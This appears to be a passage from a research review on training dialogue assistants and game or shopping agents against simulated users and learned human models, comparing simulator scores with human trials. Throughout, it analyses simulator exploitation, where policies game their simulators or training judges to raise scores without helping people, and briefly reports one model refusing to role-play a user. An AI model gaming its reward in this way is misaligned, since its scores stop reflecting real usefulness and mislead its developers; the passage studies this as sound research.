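Success rates usually drop when people replace the training simulator. All six systems that Shi and colleagues tested did worse with people, by 1.9 to 19.7 points. Two of Kreyssig and colleagues' policies can be compared with results on their own training simulators, and these dropped by 6.2 and 11.4 points. *Budgeted Policy Learning for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019) tested four agents on people after training them in simulation. All four had lower success rates with people, but their ranking stayed the same, and the paper's own method dropped least. The broadband system is the exception. In most of these comparisons, a program scored the simulated dialogues and people scored the real ones, so the exact sizes of the changes are less reliable than their direction.

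The drops with people are far smaller than cross-simulator tests would suggest. Systems that succeeded in 20% to 36% of dialogues with Shi and colleagues' agenda simulators solved between 61% and 82% of people's problems. People can rephrase a question that the system didn't understand, or settle for a restaurant that is nearly right, and a simulated user may have no rule for doing either. On this evidence, a second simulator can help a developer choose between policies, but a sharp drop in success with that simulator is weak evidence of a similar drop with people.

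It is also hard to say how much of any drop comes from exploitation. The best-documented cause is a coverage gap, the missing "anything else" question. The strongest sign of exploitation is that the neural-trained policies got worse with longer training, but this appeared with a simulator and not clearly with people. None of these teams corrected the suspected error and retrained, which would have distinguished exploitation from a coverage gap.

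A drop also doesn't mean that training did harm. Neither of the two main studies tested an older, hand-written system with people alongside the trained ones. The broadband trial and the first Alexa test did, and the simulator-trained policy performed better in both. But both policies had limited room to exploit their simulators, and a team with a new method has more reason to publish a success than a failure.

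## Trials with people: language-model assistants

Suh and colleagues trained copies of one assistant, changing only the simulated user, then had people compare some of the copies with each other and with the untrained original. The trials with booking systems rarely included an untrained system or changed only the simulator.

The assistant was a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family played the user in four versions:

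- *Plain role-play.* The model receives a short summary of what the user wants and writes all of the user's messages.
- *Role-play with a real opening.* The first message comes from a real WildChat conversation, and the model writes the rest.
- *Role-play with personas.* The conversation has a real opening, and the model also receives a randomly chosen character, such as a careless typist or an impatient user who answers questions with "just guess".
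- *Fine-tuned.* The model is trained further on the user's side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations. It also starts from a real opening.

For each request, the assistant held five practice conversations of up to five turns. Training reinforced its replies in conversations that the two judge models scored above the average of the five. One run took roughly 100,000 conversations.

### What people preferred

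The team recruited 283 people online to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic from a list, answered a few questions and then exchanged at least five messages with two unnamed assistants. Both assistants answered every message, and their replies appeared side by side. The participant picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from there. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants, and a tie counted as half a win.

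| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9 |
| Fine-tuned against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8 |
| Fine-tuned against plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1 |

Training with plain role-play made no detectable difference to people, while training with the fine-tuned simulator gave a modest improvement. Participants often described the replies of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as natural and attentive to context, though some found them too long or too literary. They liked the complete, tidy drafts of the assistant trained with role-play, but often said it was stiff and used too many bullet points.

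The trial included only the weakest form of role-play. Plain role-play also lacked the real opening messages that the fine-tuned simulator had, so more realistic replies later in the conversation may not fully explain the 57.3%.

The side-by-side format also limited what the trial could measure. Both assistants always answered the same conversation, so each was continuing one that the other had partly written. The trial therefore measured which reply people preferred at each point, but not which assistant would have led them to a better essay if it had run the whole conversation.

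### WildBench and the size of the simulator

Suh and colleagues tested all the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 conversations held back from the WildChat release. The assistant reads a recorded conversation and writes only the last reply. Three language models not used in training then check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements, and the majority decides.

| Assistant trained with | Requirements met | Win rate against untrained |
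|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with a real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Recorded conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

The fine-tuned simulator leads plain role-play by 7.9 points. Using real openings closes 3.0 points of that gap, and personas close another 1.1. The four simulators ranked in the same order when the team repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant.

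The last row is a check on the value of simulation. Its assistant practised single replies to recorded conversations, with the same judges and learning algorithm, and did about as well as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. It has an advantage on WildBench, because the test has the same form as its training. In whole conversations with five different simulated users, it scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 below the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. The trial with people did not include it, so the trial doesn't show whether training with a good simulator is better for users than training on the recordings the simulator was built from.

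Larger models made better fine-tuned simulators but not clearly better role-players. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements. With simulators that role-played personas, assistants met 57.7% using the original 14-billion-parameter model, and 57.5% and 59.2% using newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Neither difference from the original was statistically significant. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently as a user without becoming more typical of users. The paper's margins of error account only for the choice of test conversations. Each figure comes from a single training run, and another run might change the smaller differences.

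### A gain that people did not see

The team also had every assistant talk to every simulated user, and to a second fine-tuned simulator that no assistant had trained with. The table gives the judges' average scores, rescaled to 0–100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Plain role-play | Real opening | Personas | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
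| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator has the highest score in every row. The assistant trained with plain role-play scores almost as high when plain role-play simulates the user, but about 10 points lower when either fine-tuned simulator does. Suh and colleagues conclude that cross-simulator tests can substitute for trials with people, because in both, the assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator came first.

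The comparison with the untrained assistant is less reassuring. When tested with the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with plain role-play beat the untrained one by 12.0 points (72.9 to 60.9), more than half the 21.6-point gain of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. People noticed no improvement, though a developer relying on this test would have expected them to.

The judges are the most likely reason. The scores in the table appear to come from the same two judges that supplied the training reward. The paper describes the scores as test rewards on the judges' usual scale, and it mentions different judges only for WildBench. A cross-simulator test like this changes the simulated user but keeps the judges. If an assistant has learned to write in a way those judges score highly, it keeps that advantage whichever simulator plays the user.

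The results on WildBench, which has different judges, fit this explanation. On WildBench, the assistant trained against a plain role-playing simulator gained 2.5 points over the untrained assistant, and the one trained against a fine-tuned simulator gained 10.4. The first gain is 24% of the second, compared with 56% in the cross-simulator test. With people, the two assistants scored 0.6 and 8.1 points above an even split, a share of 7%. But WildBench also differs in its tasks and format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judges. Rescoring the simulated conversations with judges that had no part in training would isolate it, but Suh and colleagues don't report such a test.

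The difference in tasks may also have mattered. The simulated conversations covered all kinds of WildChat requests, while people did only writing tasks. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator led the one trained with plain role-play by 12.9 points in creative writing, its widest lead, and by an insignificant margin in mathematics and coding. Its overall gain over the untrained model was only 10.4 points. Unless its gain in creative writing was unusually large, training with plain role-play did not improve the assistant at that kind of task.

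The models' small size is a weaker explanation for this discrepancy, because people did notice the improvement from the fine-tuned simulator in an assistant of the same size. But it is a good reason to be cautious about applying these results to larger assistants, which start with fewer obvious faults for any simulator to correct.

Part of the discrepancy may also be chance. If people's true preference for the assistant trained with plain role-play were 54.9%, the top of its interval, that assistant would have achieved 60% of the gain of the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, a share similar to that in the cross-simulator test. Most plausibly, plain role-play produced a small real improvement that the training judges exaggerated and the trial was too small to detect.

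### Does the gap grow during a conversation?

An assistant that handles unfamiliar behaviour badly could fall further behind with each turn. Suh and colleagues tested this by comparing the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the one trained on role-play with real openings. With a role-played user, the gap between their scores stayed about the same in longer conversations. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, both assistants scored lower in longer conversations, and the score of the one trained on role-play fell faster.

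The researchers compare this to the way errors build up as a system drifts from the situations it was trained on. However, each point on their graph averages conversations that ended at a given length, and the simulated user decides when to stop. Long conversations may be the ones that were already going badly, and the two assistants' long conversations may have involved different requests. Following the same conversations from turn to turn would be more convincing.

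In the human trial, every participant stayed for at least five turns, which avoids most of this problem. The fine-tuned-trained assistant's win rate tended to rise over the turns, but the trend is only suggestive because, with about 90 participants per pair, the margin of error for a single turn is around 10 points.

### Better results with role-played users

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant with role-played users and found that people did prefer it. Suh and colleagues reused much of this study, including its prompt for the simulated user, a scoring rubric and the three writing tasks, so their different result needs explaining.

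| | Suh and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
| Role-played user | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | GPT-4o mini |
| Training tasks | All kinds of WildChat requests | Articles, programming, mathematics |
| Reward | Helpfulness | Task success and interactivity, less a charge for length |
| People's task | Pick the better reply at each turn | Rate one assistant over a whole conversation |

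Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people, who each wrote a document over at least eight turns with the trained assistant, the original model, or the original model prompted to ask questions. Of those who used the trained assistant, 56.9% gave their document one of the top marks, compared with 39.3% for the original model. The paper's summary reports this 17.6-point difference as a 17.6% increase in satisfaction. The percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people, which would give the difference a margin of error of about 18 points. The result for engagement is firmer, with 63.8% finding the trained assistant highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the original. People using the trained assistant also finished 10.4% faster than those using the original model and 15.6% faster than those using the prompted one.

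The reward probably explains much of the contrast with the later study. Wu and colleagues score a conversation as

task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity.

For documents, task success measures how closely the final draft matches the simulated user's target article. Length is the number of tokens the user reads and writes, λ sets the penalty for each one, and a language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. To score a single reply, the program simulates the next turn or two between the assistant and the user several times and averages the results.

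In one example, a simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words but leaves out several details. The assistant either guesses them and writes the code or asks about them first. A judge of immediate helpfulness rates the guess higher, although the resulting code is wrong. When the conversation continues for two turns, the question scores much higher because the user's answer leads to correct code.

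The rubric that Suh and colleagues borrowed appears to be this helpfulness score, which Wu and colleagues had tried as an alternative reward and found inferior. Suh and colleagues applied it to whole conversations, so a useful question could still be rewarded for its effect later in the conversation. But their reward had no target document, no penalty for length and no explicit credit for drawing the user out, so it depended more on the judges' preferences.

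The simulated user's task was also easier in Wu and colleagues' design. It mainly had to answer a question truthfully based on its goal, which a cooperative role-player can do well. The short look-ahead left its errors little time to build up.

The tasks and baselines favoured Wu and colleagues too. Their training included document writing, the same type of work as in the trial. The original Llama model rarely asked questions, even when it needed to, so training had an obvious fault to correct. On a separate set of ambiguous questions, the original model asked for clarification 16% of the time, compared with 53% for a version trained on the programming task. Asking more questions would improve ratings of whole conversations, but it could count against an assistant in a side-by-side comparison if its rival produced a draft instead.

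The same trained version also asked for clarification on 28% of questions that were already clear, up from 10%. One person in the writing trial complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given. This could be a mild case of simulator exploitation, since a cooperative simulated user might repeat itself without objecting, but Wu and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

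Their trial shows that training with role-played users can produce an assistant that people like better. The trial didn't include an assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator, so it doesn't contradict Suh and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning the simulator works better. *UserRL* (2025), which trained agents with simulated users in eight environments, claims success with real users only "in certain evaluations".

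### Resemblance and usefulness

Fine-tuned simulators do not always resemble people more closely than general-purpose models do. UserLM-8B, built in much the same way as Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator, scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, while GPT-4o scored 71.2. A simulator that scores low on resemblance can still be good for training.

A resemblance score may test a simulator on a different task from the one it is used for. The User-Sim Index tested UserLM-8B on detailed customer roles, whereas Suh and colleagues' simulator only had to continue a conversation from a short statement of what the user wanted, as in its training data.

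A simulator's errors also do little damage in training unless they favour one way of replying over another. A simulator could get users' punctuation badly wrong without favouring any kind of reply. But if it accepted every first draft, the assistant would gain nothing by asking what the user wanted.

The variety of the simulated user's behaviour also matters. Suh and colleagues argue that role-players are so predictable that the assistant sees only a narrow range of conversations. Fine-tuned simulators withhold information or are ambiguous more often, and practising with them can also help the assistant with easier users. Bao and colleagues found that a two-billion-parameter agent trained on replies with missing sentences succeeded with 84.1% of users who left nothing out, compared with 82.3% for an agent trained only on complete replies. This result came from their own training method and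 a single set of booking tasks, with sentences removed at random.

Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of how closely the simulators resembled people with the WildBench results of the assistants trained against them. Three measures ranked the simulators in roughly the same order as WildBench ranked their assistants: how close each message was in meaning to what the person said next, how message lengths varied, and whether the simulator ended the conversation when the person did. Role-players almost never ended the conversation. Average word length and capitalisation had no clear relation to the assistants' results. With nine measures and so few simulators, some of the agreement could have arisen by chance, and the team advises against relying on any one measure.

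Phan and colleagues designed their simulator, MIMESIS, to be useful for training as well as to resemble people. They first trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 21.2 million examples to predict people's messages. They then trained it to write a private thought before each message, using 2,155 conversations in which users had explained why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies.

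The last stage was reinforcement learning on 24 simulation tasks. One task rewards the simulator for showing, at a suitable moment, one of 13 difficult habits, such as judging replies by an unstated standard or tightening the requirements after the assistant has made progress. The reward is halved if the simulator announces the habit instead of showing it, which it did in 41% of its early attempts. A third of the task's examples call for no difficult habit, to keep the simulator from becoming uncooperative with everyone.

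The team then trained one agent with MIMESIS and another with GPT-5.5 in the user's role.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | MIMESIS |
|---|---|---|
| Match with people's communication style on τ-bench, out of 100 | 55.2 | 51.8 |
| Similarity of writing style, from 1 to 5 | 3.81 | 3.70 |
| Conversations that match people's in interaction and flow of information | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Average error in the agent's success rate on τ-bench | 18.8 points | 6.9 points |
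| Trained agent's average score with nine other simulators | 26.1 | 29.5 |

MIMESIS was no better than GPT-5.5 at sounding like a person by the first two measures. It was much closer to people in how it gave out information and in how hard it made the agent's task, and the agent trained with it scored higher. A comparison of only two simulators can't show which of these qualities led to the higher score. All nine test users were language models too, so the scores don't show how either agent would do with people.

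One simulator can also resemble people much more closely than another but train an assistant only slightly better. Naous and colleagues compared a role-playing and a fine-tuned version of a four-billion-parameter model, and used each to train a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. On a combined measure of ten text statistics, where 1 is a perfect match with people, the role-playing simulator scored 0.59 and the fine-tuned one 0.75. On WildBench, the untrained assistant met 28.8% of the requirements, the one trained with the role-playing simulator met 39.8%, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 40.6%.

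In Naous and colleagues' experiment, role-play thus produced 93% of the gain that the fine-tuned simulator did. In Suh and colleagues' experiment with an assistant of the same size, role-play with real openings produced only 46%. Naous and colleagues scored every turn instead of the whole conversation and used a different judge and smaller simulators, and any of these differences could have narrowed the gap. The fine-tuned simulator did better in both studies, but the size of its advantage clearly depends on the rest of the training set-up.

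### Harm or no gain?

In Suh and colleagues' trial, training with plain role-play raised the assistant's score with its own simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5, but people liked the assistant about as much as before. The interval of 46.5% to 54.9% rules out both a large loss and a large gain. The cross-simulator table also shows no harm, since every trained assistant beat the untrained one with every simulated user. The training with plain role-play was still mostly wasted, because the same amount of practice with a better simulator produced an assistant that people preferred.

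People can prefer an assistant overall even if it has become worse in some ways, because improvements elsewhere make up for the losses. The participants' comments suggest this happened to some extent, with fuller drafts but a stiffer style. The trial also tested only one version of each assistant, saved when its score on separate practice conversations had just levelled off. So it can't show whether people's preference had risen earlier in training and then fallen, or whether it would have fallen with further training.

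Phan and colleagues' detailed results show a clearer decline on one of the five tasks their agents practised, persuading a simulated user. The agent trained with GPT-5.5 scored lower than the untrained agent with all eight unfamiliar simulators tested, averaging 34.6 compared with 44.0. A ninth simulator, Claude Opus 5, refused to play the user. The agent trained with MIMESIS practised the same five tasks and averaged 43.7, so competition between tasks is unlikely to fully explain the decline.

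The GPT-5.5-trained agent may have learned arguments that worked only on GPT-5.5, although Phan and colleagues don't report its score with that model. Across all eight tasks, the agent still scored higher than the untrained one with every simulator, averaging 26.1 compared with 18.5. The overall average therefore doesn't show that the agent got worse at one of the skills it had been trained to improve.

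## Policies trained against learned models of game partners and shoppers

Cooperative video games use the same scoring rules whether an agent plays with people or with a model of people, so researchers can compare the two scores directly. Many dialogue trials were weaker in this respect, because a program scored the simulated conversations and people scored the real ones. As in most dialogue training, the model of people only responds to the agent, and the rules of the game set the reward.

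Most of these models come from *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to copy recorded human moves. Each training example pairs a situation s with the move a that a person made in it. The network gives every possible move a probability, and training reduces the average of −ln p(a | s), known as the cross-entropy. An example contributes 0.69 to this average if the network gave the person's move a probability of 50%, and 2.30 if it gave it 10%. Fine-tuned user simulators learn the same way, with words in place of moves.

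A clone only repeats what people tended to do in similar situations and has no goal. One unusual move, by the clone or the agent it plays with, can therefore lead it into a situation that no recording covers.

### A cooking game with a cloned partner

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, then dish up the soup and serve it for 20 points, which count for both. They can easily get in each other's way, and each has to guess what the other will do next. The team designed five kitchens with different coordination problems.

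Game agents trained without human data usually learn by *self-play*, practising with copies of themselves. This works well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help the agent, but when players share a score, a partner's mistake hurts both. In one of the paper's examples, an agent makes a move that would earn 8 points if its partner played perfectly, but the partner makes a different move and they get 1.

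To build the human model, the team recorded 12 to 17 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They split the recordings in half and trained a clone on each half. One clone became the agent's practice partner, and the other, the "proxy", stood in for people in later tests. Both were small networks that took 64 hand-picked features of the game as input, such as the position of the nearest onion. The clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the team made them move at random after three steps in the same place.

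In most kitchens, an agent that trained with a competent clone from the start left the cooking to it. This isn't simulator exploitation, because the agent would have received more reward by learning to cook. To prevent this free-riding, the team began with self-play in four of the five kitchens and gradually brought in the clone.

The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the proxy. The clone-trained agent did much better with the proxy than they did, but still fell short of the paper's "gold standard", an agent trained with the proxy itself. Carroll and colleagues attribute this shortfall to differences between the training clone and the proxy, which is also a clone. Both clones came from the same pool of players, so a real partner would probably differ more from the training clone than the proxy did.

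A planning agent suffered much more from the same mismatch. It searched for the best sequence of moves, assuming its partner would move exactly as the training clone predicted. It did well when the prediction was right, but with the proxy as its partner, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. Such loops were more likely because the team had removed all randomness from both clones to make planning feasible. A human partner would probably have stepped aside.

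The team then recruited 60 people and paired each with one agent for all five kitchens. They compared the clone-trained agent with two agents trained without human data, one through plain self-play and the other in a population of three agents that practised together. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall lead over each was statistically significant but smaller than when the agents were paired with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents' awkward habits, which a clone can't do.

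The result also depends somewhat on the team's decision to exclude 41 games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the lead over plain self-play is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

The learned model therefore helped overall. Carroll and colleagues predict that reinforcement learning "will exploit" a clone's errors in unfamiliar situations, but they don't report any behaviour that earned points with the clone and failed with people. The agent had no clear advantage in the two kitchens where the clone was a poor model of people, which could reflect either exploitation or a coverage gap.

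The clone behaved more erratically than a self-play partner, so it may also have helped by forcing the agent to cope with more situations, whether or not it resembled people. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation unlikely but could not rule it out.

### Varied partners without human data

Later evidence made that explanation more plausible. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points. They kept three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. Agents from different starting points develop different habits, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise around the kitchen, and the three versions differ in skill. They then trained a new agent with all 96 as partners, a method they call fictitious co-play.

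In the human trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents, including a clone-trained agent modelled on the 2019 one. Teams with the co-play agent delivered the most soup, and teams with the clone-trained agent delivered more than teams with a plain self-play agent.

The t statistics, each a difference divided by its standard error, show the relative sizes of these differences. The co-play agent led the clone-trained agent with t = 7.8, the clone-trained agent led the self-play agent with t = 4.5, and the co-play agent led the self-play agent with t = 12.3. Because 7.8 and 4.5 add up to 12.3, the standard errors must be about equal. Training with a clone therefore produced about 37% (4.5/12.3) of the co-play method's improvement over self-play.

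By the same calculation, an agent from a population of 32 that all practised with each other achieved 33%. This is not significantly different from the clone-trained agent's share, even though only the clone-trained agent used human data. Strouse and colleagues suggest that the population in the 2019 study did worse because it had only three members. Part of the advantage of training with a clone in that study may therefore have come from comparison with a weak baseline.

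People preferred the clone-trained agent to the one from the population of 32, even though teams with either agent delivered similar amounts of soup. They also preferred the co-play agent to the clone-trained one, but this difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

The co-play method depended on training with partners of varied skill. When the team removed the untrained and half-trained partners, the agent's average with a cloned human partner fell from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7, and its results with people also fell sharply. People rarely moved during the games, which an agent trained by plain self-play is not used to, but the co-play and clone-trained agents had seen similar behaviour in training.

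The clone-trained agent's weakness seems to come more from training with too few styles of play than from exploiting the clone's errors. A single clone offers only one style, learned from a handful of games. In kitchens with two pots, people used both about equally, but the clone-trained agent strongly favoured one. The co-play agent also scored higher than the clone-trained agent when each was paired with a second clone, trained on the other half of the same recordings. If the clone-trained agent had gained many points from errors typical of clones, it should have had an advantage in that test. This evidence isn't conclusive, because two clones can have different errors, and Strouse and colleagues did not look for exploitation directly.

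Their clones also learned from less data, with 12,000 human moves per kitchen (five two-player games of 1,200 steps) compared with about 36,000 in the 2019 study. Both teams split the moves between two clones. The new clones played better than the old ones in three kitchens and worse in two, so the smaller dataset may not have mattered much. Still, the trial compares co-play with one fairly basic human model, not with the best that human data could provide.

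### Partners with unusual preferences

Artificial partners can also fail to cover some strategies. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, found this in a kitchen that offers both onion and tomato soup, where the tomatoes are far away. Every partner produced by fictitious co-play learned to make only onion soup because that earned points faster. An agent trained with these partners ignored a player who was collecting tomatoes and spoiled the soup by adding onions.

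To fill this gap, the team gave each artificial partner a private reward that attached random values to events such as picking up a tomato, so a partner might be rewarded heavily for picking up tomatoes or very little for serving soup. The final agent trained with a varied selection of these partners and some that played for the normal score. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, it scored 277.9, while three agents trained only with score-seeking partners scored between 15.6 and 23.3.

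The team also tested the agents with 60 people, who generally preferred the new agent. In a kitchen where the cooks can save time by passing onions across a counter, it scored clearly higher with people than the three other agents. With cloned partners in the same kitchen, it averaged 107, slightly below the 110 of the best other agent. A developer who tested only with clones would have missed the improvement. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the clones covering only a narrow range of the ways people play. The trial did not include a clone-trained agent, so it doesn't show whether training with a learned human model helps or leads to exploitation.

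A generative model can add variety to the simulated partners while still learning from human data. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a network to compress each recorded game into a short list of numbers, z, that describes a player's style. A second network predicts the player's moves from z and the game so far. Drawing a new z at random produces a new partner, whose style may fall between those of recorded players.

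Eighty people played with nine agents in two difficult kitchens. In the harder one, which offered two soups, the ordinary clone-trained agent did better than every agent trained directly with a population of artificial partners. This reverses the result of Strouse and colleagues, probably because people make both soups, while artificial partners may all overlook one. One population in the trial never used tomatoes. It was built with the method from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which trains partners to follow incompatible habits. In that paper's own trial, the resulting agent had outscored expert human partners.

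Replacing the clone with a generative model fitted to the same kind of recordings of human play helped in only one of the two kitchens. The best agent trained with a generative model that had learned first from artificial partners and then from a small amount of human play. This agent beat the strongest older method by 60% in one kitchen and 43% in the other.

Liang and colleagues did not test the clone-trained agents with a cloned partner because they assumed, without measuring it, that such agents "can easily exploit" that kind of test. With real people, the learned human model clearly helped in the harder kitchen, and the trial showed no sign of exploitation.

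Some recent work uses human models in other ways. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) trains agents with varied artificial partners and uses a clone only for testing, alongside people. The agent in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) predicts its partner's behaviour during the game. If it expects the person to deliver a finished soup, for example, it starts preparing onions for the next one. It scored higher with human partners in all five kitchens than a version without the predictions. This shows that a model of the partner can be useful during play as well as in training, though neither paper's results are direct evidence about exploitation.

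### An assistant that doesn't know the goal

In Overcooked, both players know that they are making soup, but a real assistant often has to work out its user's goal, as the restaurant systems did with their callers. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in the building game Minecraft. A player builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see and has to infer from the player's actions. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect change loses 1.

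The team compared eight models of the human player. Two learned to build as efficiently as possible. Three were clones, trained on some or all of 18 recorded sessions with five people. The other three combined a clone with a search that looks ahead for moves that would complete more of the house but gives more weight to moves the clone assigns a high probability. The table shows the two efficient builders and the best predictor from each of the other two types.

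| Human model | Cross-entropy on people's moves | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient builder (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Efficient builder (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with search | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 80% | 95% |

The plain clone predicted individual moves best, but after 10 minutes it had finished only about half as much of the house as people had, because its small errors added up. The search made the predictions slightly worse but brought the building pace much closer to that of people. A developer who chose a simulator by its accuracy on single moves would have picked the wrong one for reproducing a whole session.

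Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all eight. The assistants trained with models that combined a clone with search did best overall, and those trained with the efficient builders did worst. The team chose an assistant from the first group. When paired with the simulated player it had trained with, this assistant reduced the player's block changes from 245 to 179, or by 27%, and built about a quarter of the house itself.

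In the human trial, 16 people each built the same house alone and with each of three assistants. They needed significantly fewer block changes with the chosen assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an experienced human player. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others.

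Laidlaw and colleagues report no exploitation of the simulated player. The reward depended on the hidden plan, not on the simulated player's approval, so the assistant could have exploited only errors in how that player moved. Training with the learned model produced a useful assistant, but the trial did not isolate the model's contribution, because the imitation assistant also differed in its training method and no participant used an assistant trained with a plain clone. The learning algorithm also made a large difference. In an earlier experiment with a cloned player, assistants trained with a standard algorithm built at most 7% of the house, while those trained with the team's own algorithm reached 27%.

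### Simulated shoppers on Taobao

In online shopping, the simulated person's response is itself the reward, which makes exploitation easier than in Overcooked, where an agent that misleads its partner still has to get soup served. *Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) built simulated customers for Taobao, one of the largest online retail platforms. When a customer searches for something, the policy outputs a list of numbers that controls the order of the products. The customer buys something, turns to the next page or leaves. The policy receives a reward of 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. If the simulated customers buy too readily after some unusual ranking, that error directly increases the policy's reward.

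The team first ran a random ranking policy on part of the live site and collected about 400 million records. They then trained two networks against each other, one to generate customers and their searches, and one to distinguish them from real ones. The first network mainly generated the most common type of customer, so the team added terms to its objective that rewarded variety and a realistic mix. They trained the customers' behaviour with a similar adversarial method. They also trained a simulated ranking policy at the same time so that the customers would face changing rankings.

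Shi, Yu and colleagues observed that a powerful learning algorithm could do well with these simulated customers and poorly with real ones. The simulator was more reliable for policies similar to the one that had produced the records. They assumed that in practice a developer would not have access to that old policy and so could not measure how far a new one had moved away from it. But most of the recorded actions were small, meaning that the length ‖a‖ of the list of numbers, treated as a vector, was close to zero. They therefore reduced the reward for large actions:

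r′ = r / (1 + ρ max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

The experiment set ρ to 1 and μ to 0.01. A purchase earns the full point after an action of length 0.01 or less, 1/1.5 (about 0.67) after one of length 0.51, and 0.5 after one of length 1.01. The formula allows large actions, but an action of length 1.01 has to double the simulated purchase rate to earn as much as one of length 0.01 or less.

The team trained one policy with this penalty and one without it, then compared them on the live site. The policy with the penalty consistently sold more, in number of items and in total value. The two policies shared a simulator and a learning algorithm, so this is fairly direct evidence that training without the penalty optimized the policy too heavily against the simulator.

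Exploitation is still an inference, however, because the paper does not identify any ranking that appealed to simulated customers but not to real ones. Gaps in the records could produce the same result, since the penalty keeps the policy close to rankings whose effects were recorded.

Even so, the learned model helped overall. In live tests, the penalised policy led to a purchase on 10.1% of result pages, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two policies that learned from the same records without a simulator. Those are relative gains of about 5% and 3%, and the team reports that revenue rose by more than 2%. The paper gives no margins of error for the purchase rates. It also doesn't compare the unpenalised policy with the two simpler ones, so it is unclear whether training with the simulator would have helped without the penalty.

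The researchers also built a version of the simulator by behaviour cloning. They tested policies trained on each version against simulators fitted to data from a day, a week and a month later. The policy trained with the cloned customers declined faster, and after a month it performed worse than random ranking. The comparison involved no real customers, and it is unclear from the paper whether both policies faced the same later simulators.

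*Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises Virtual Taobao for assuming that the policy's actions have no effect on what the customer does in the next round. In the original equations, a ranking does affect whether the customer buys, turns the page or leaves, but a customer who turns the page keeps the same characteristics and search. After a purchase or a departure, the next customer arrives at random. Errors therefore have much less chance to build up than in a long conversation, which may help explain why the policy worked on the live site. The same simplification hides slower harms, since the policy loses no reward in training when a customer gives up on Taobao after a few bad searches.

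## Policies trained against learned models of human judgement

On Taobao, a simulated shopper acted and judged in one step, because the purchase was the reward. Developers of language models more often use a human model that only judges. This *reward model* takes a finished reply and returns a number meant to show how much a person would like it. The usual way of building and using a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

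### From comparisons to a score

People first compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives each reply a single score, r. The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which takes the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>).

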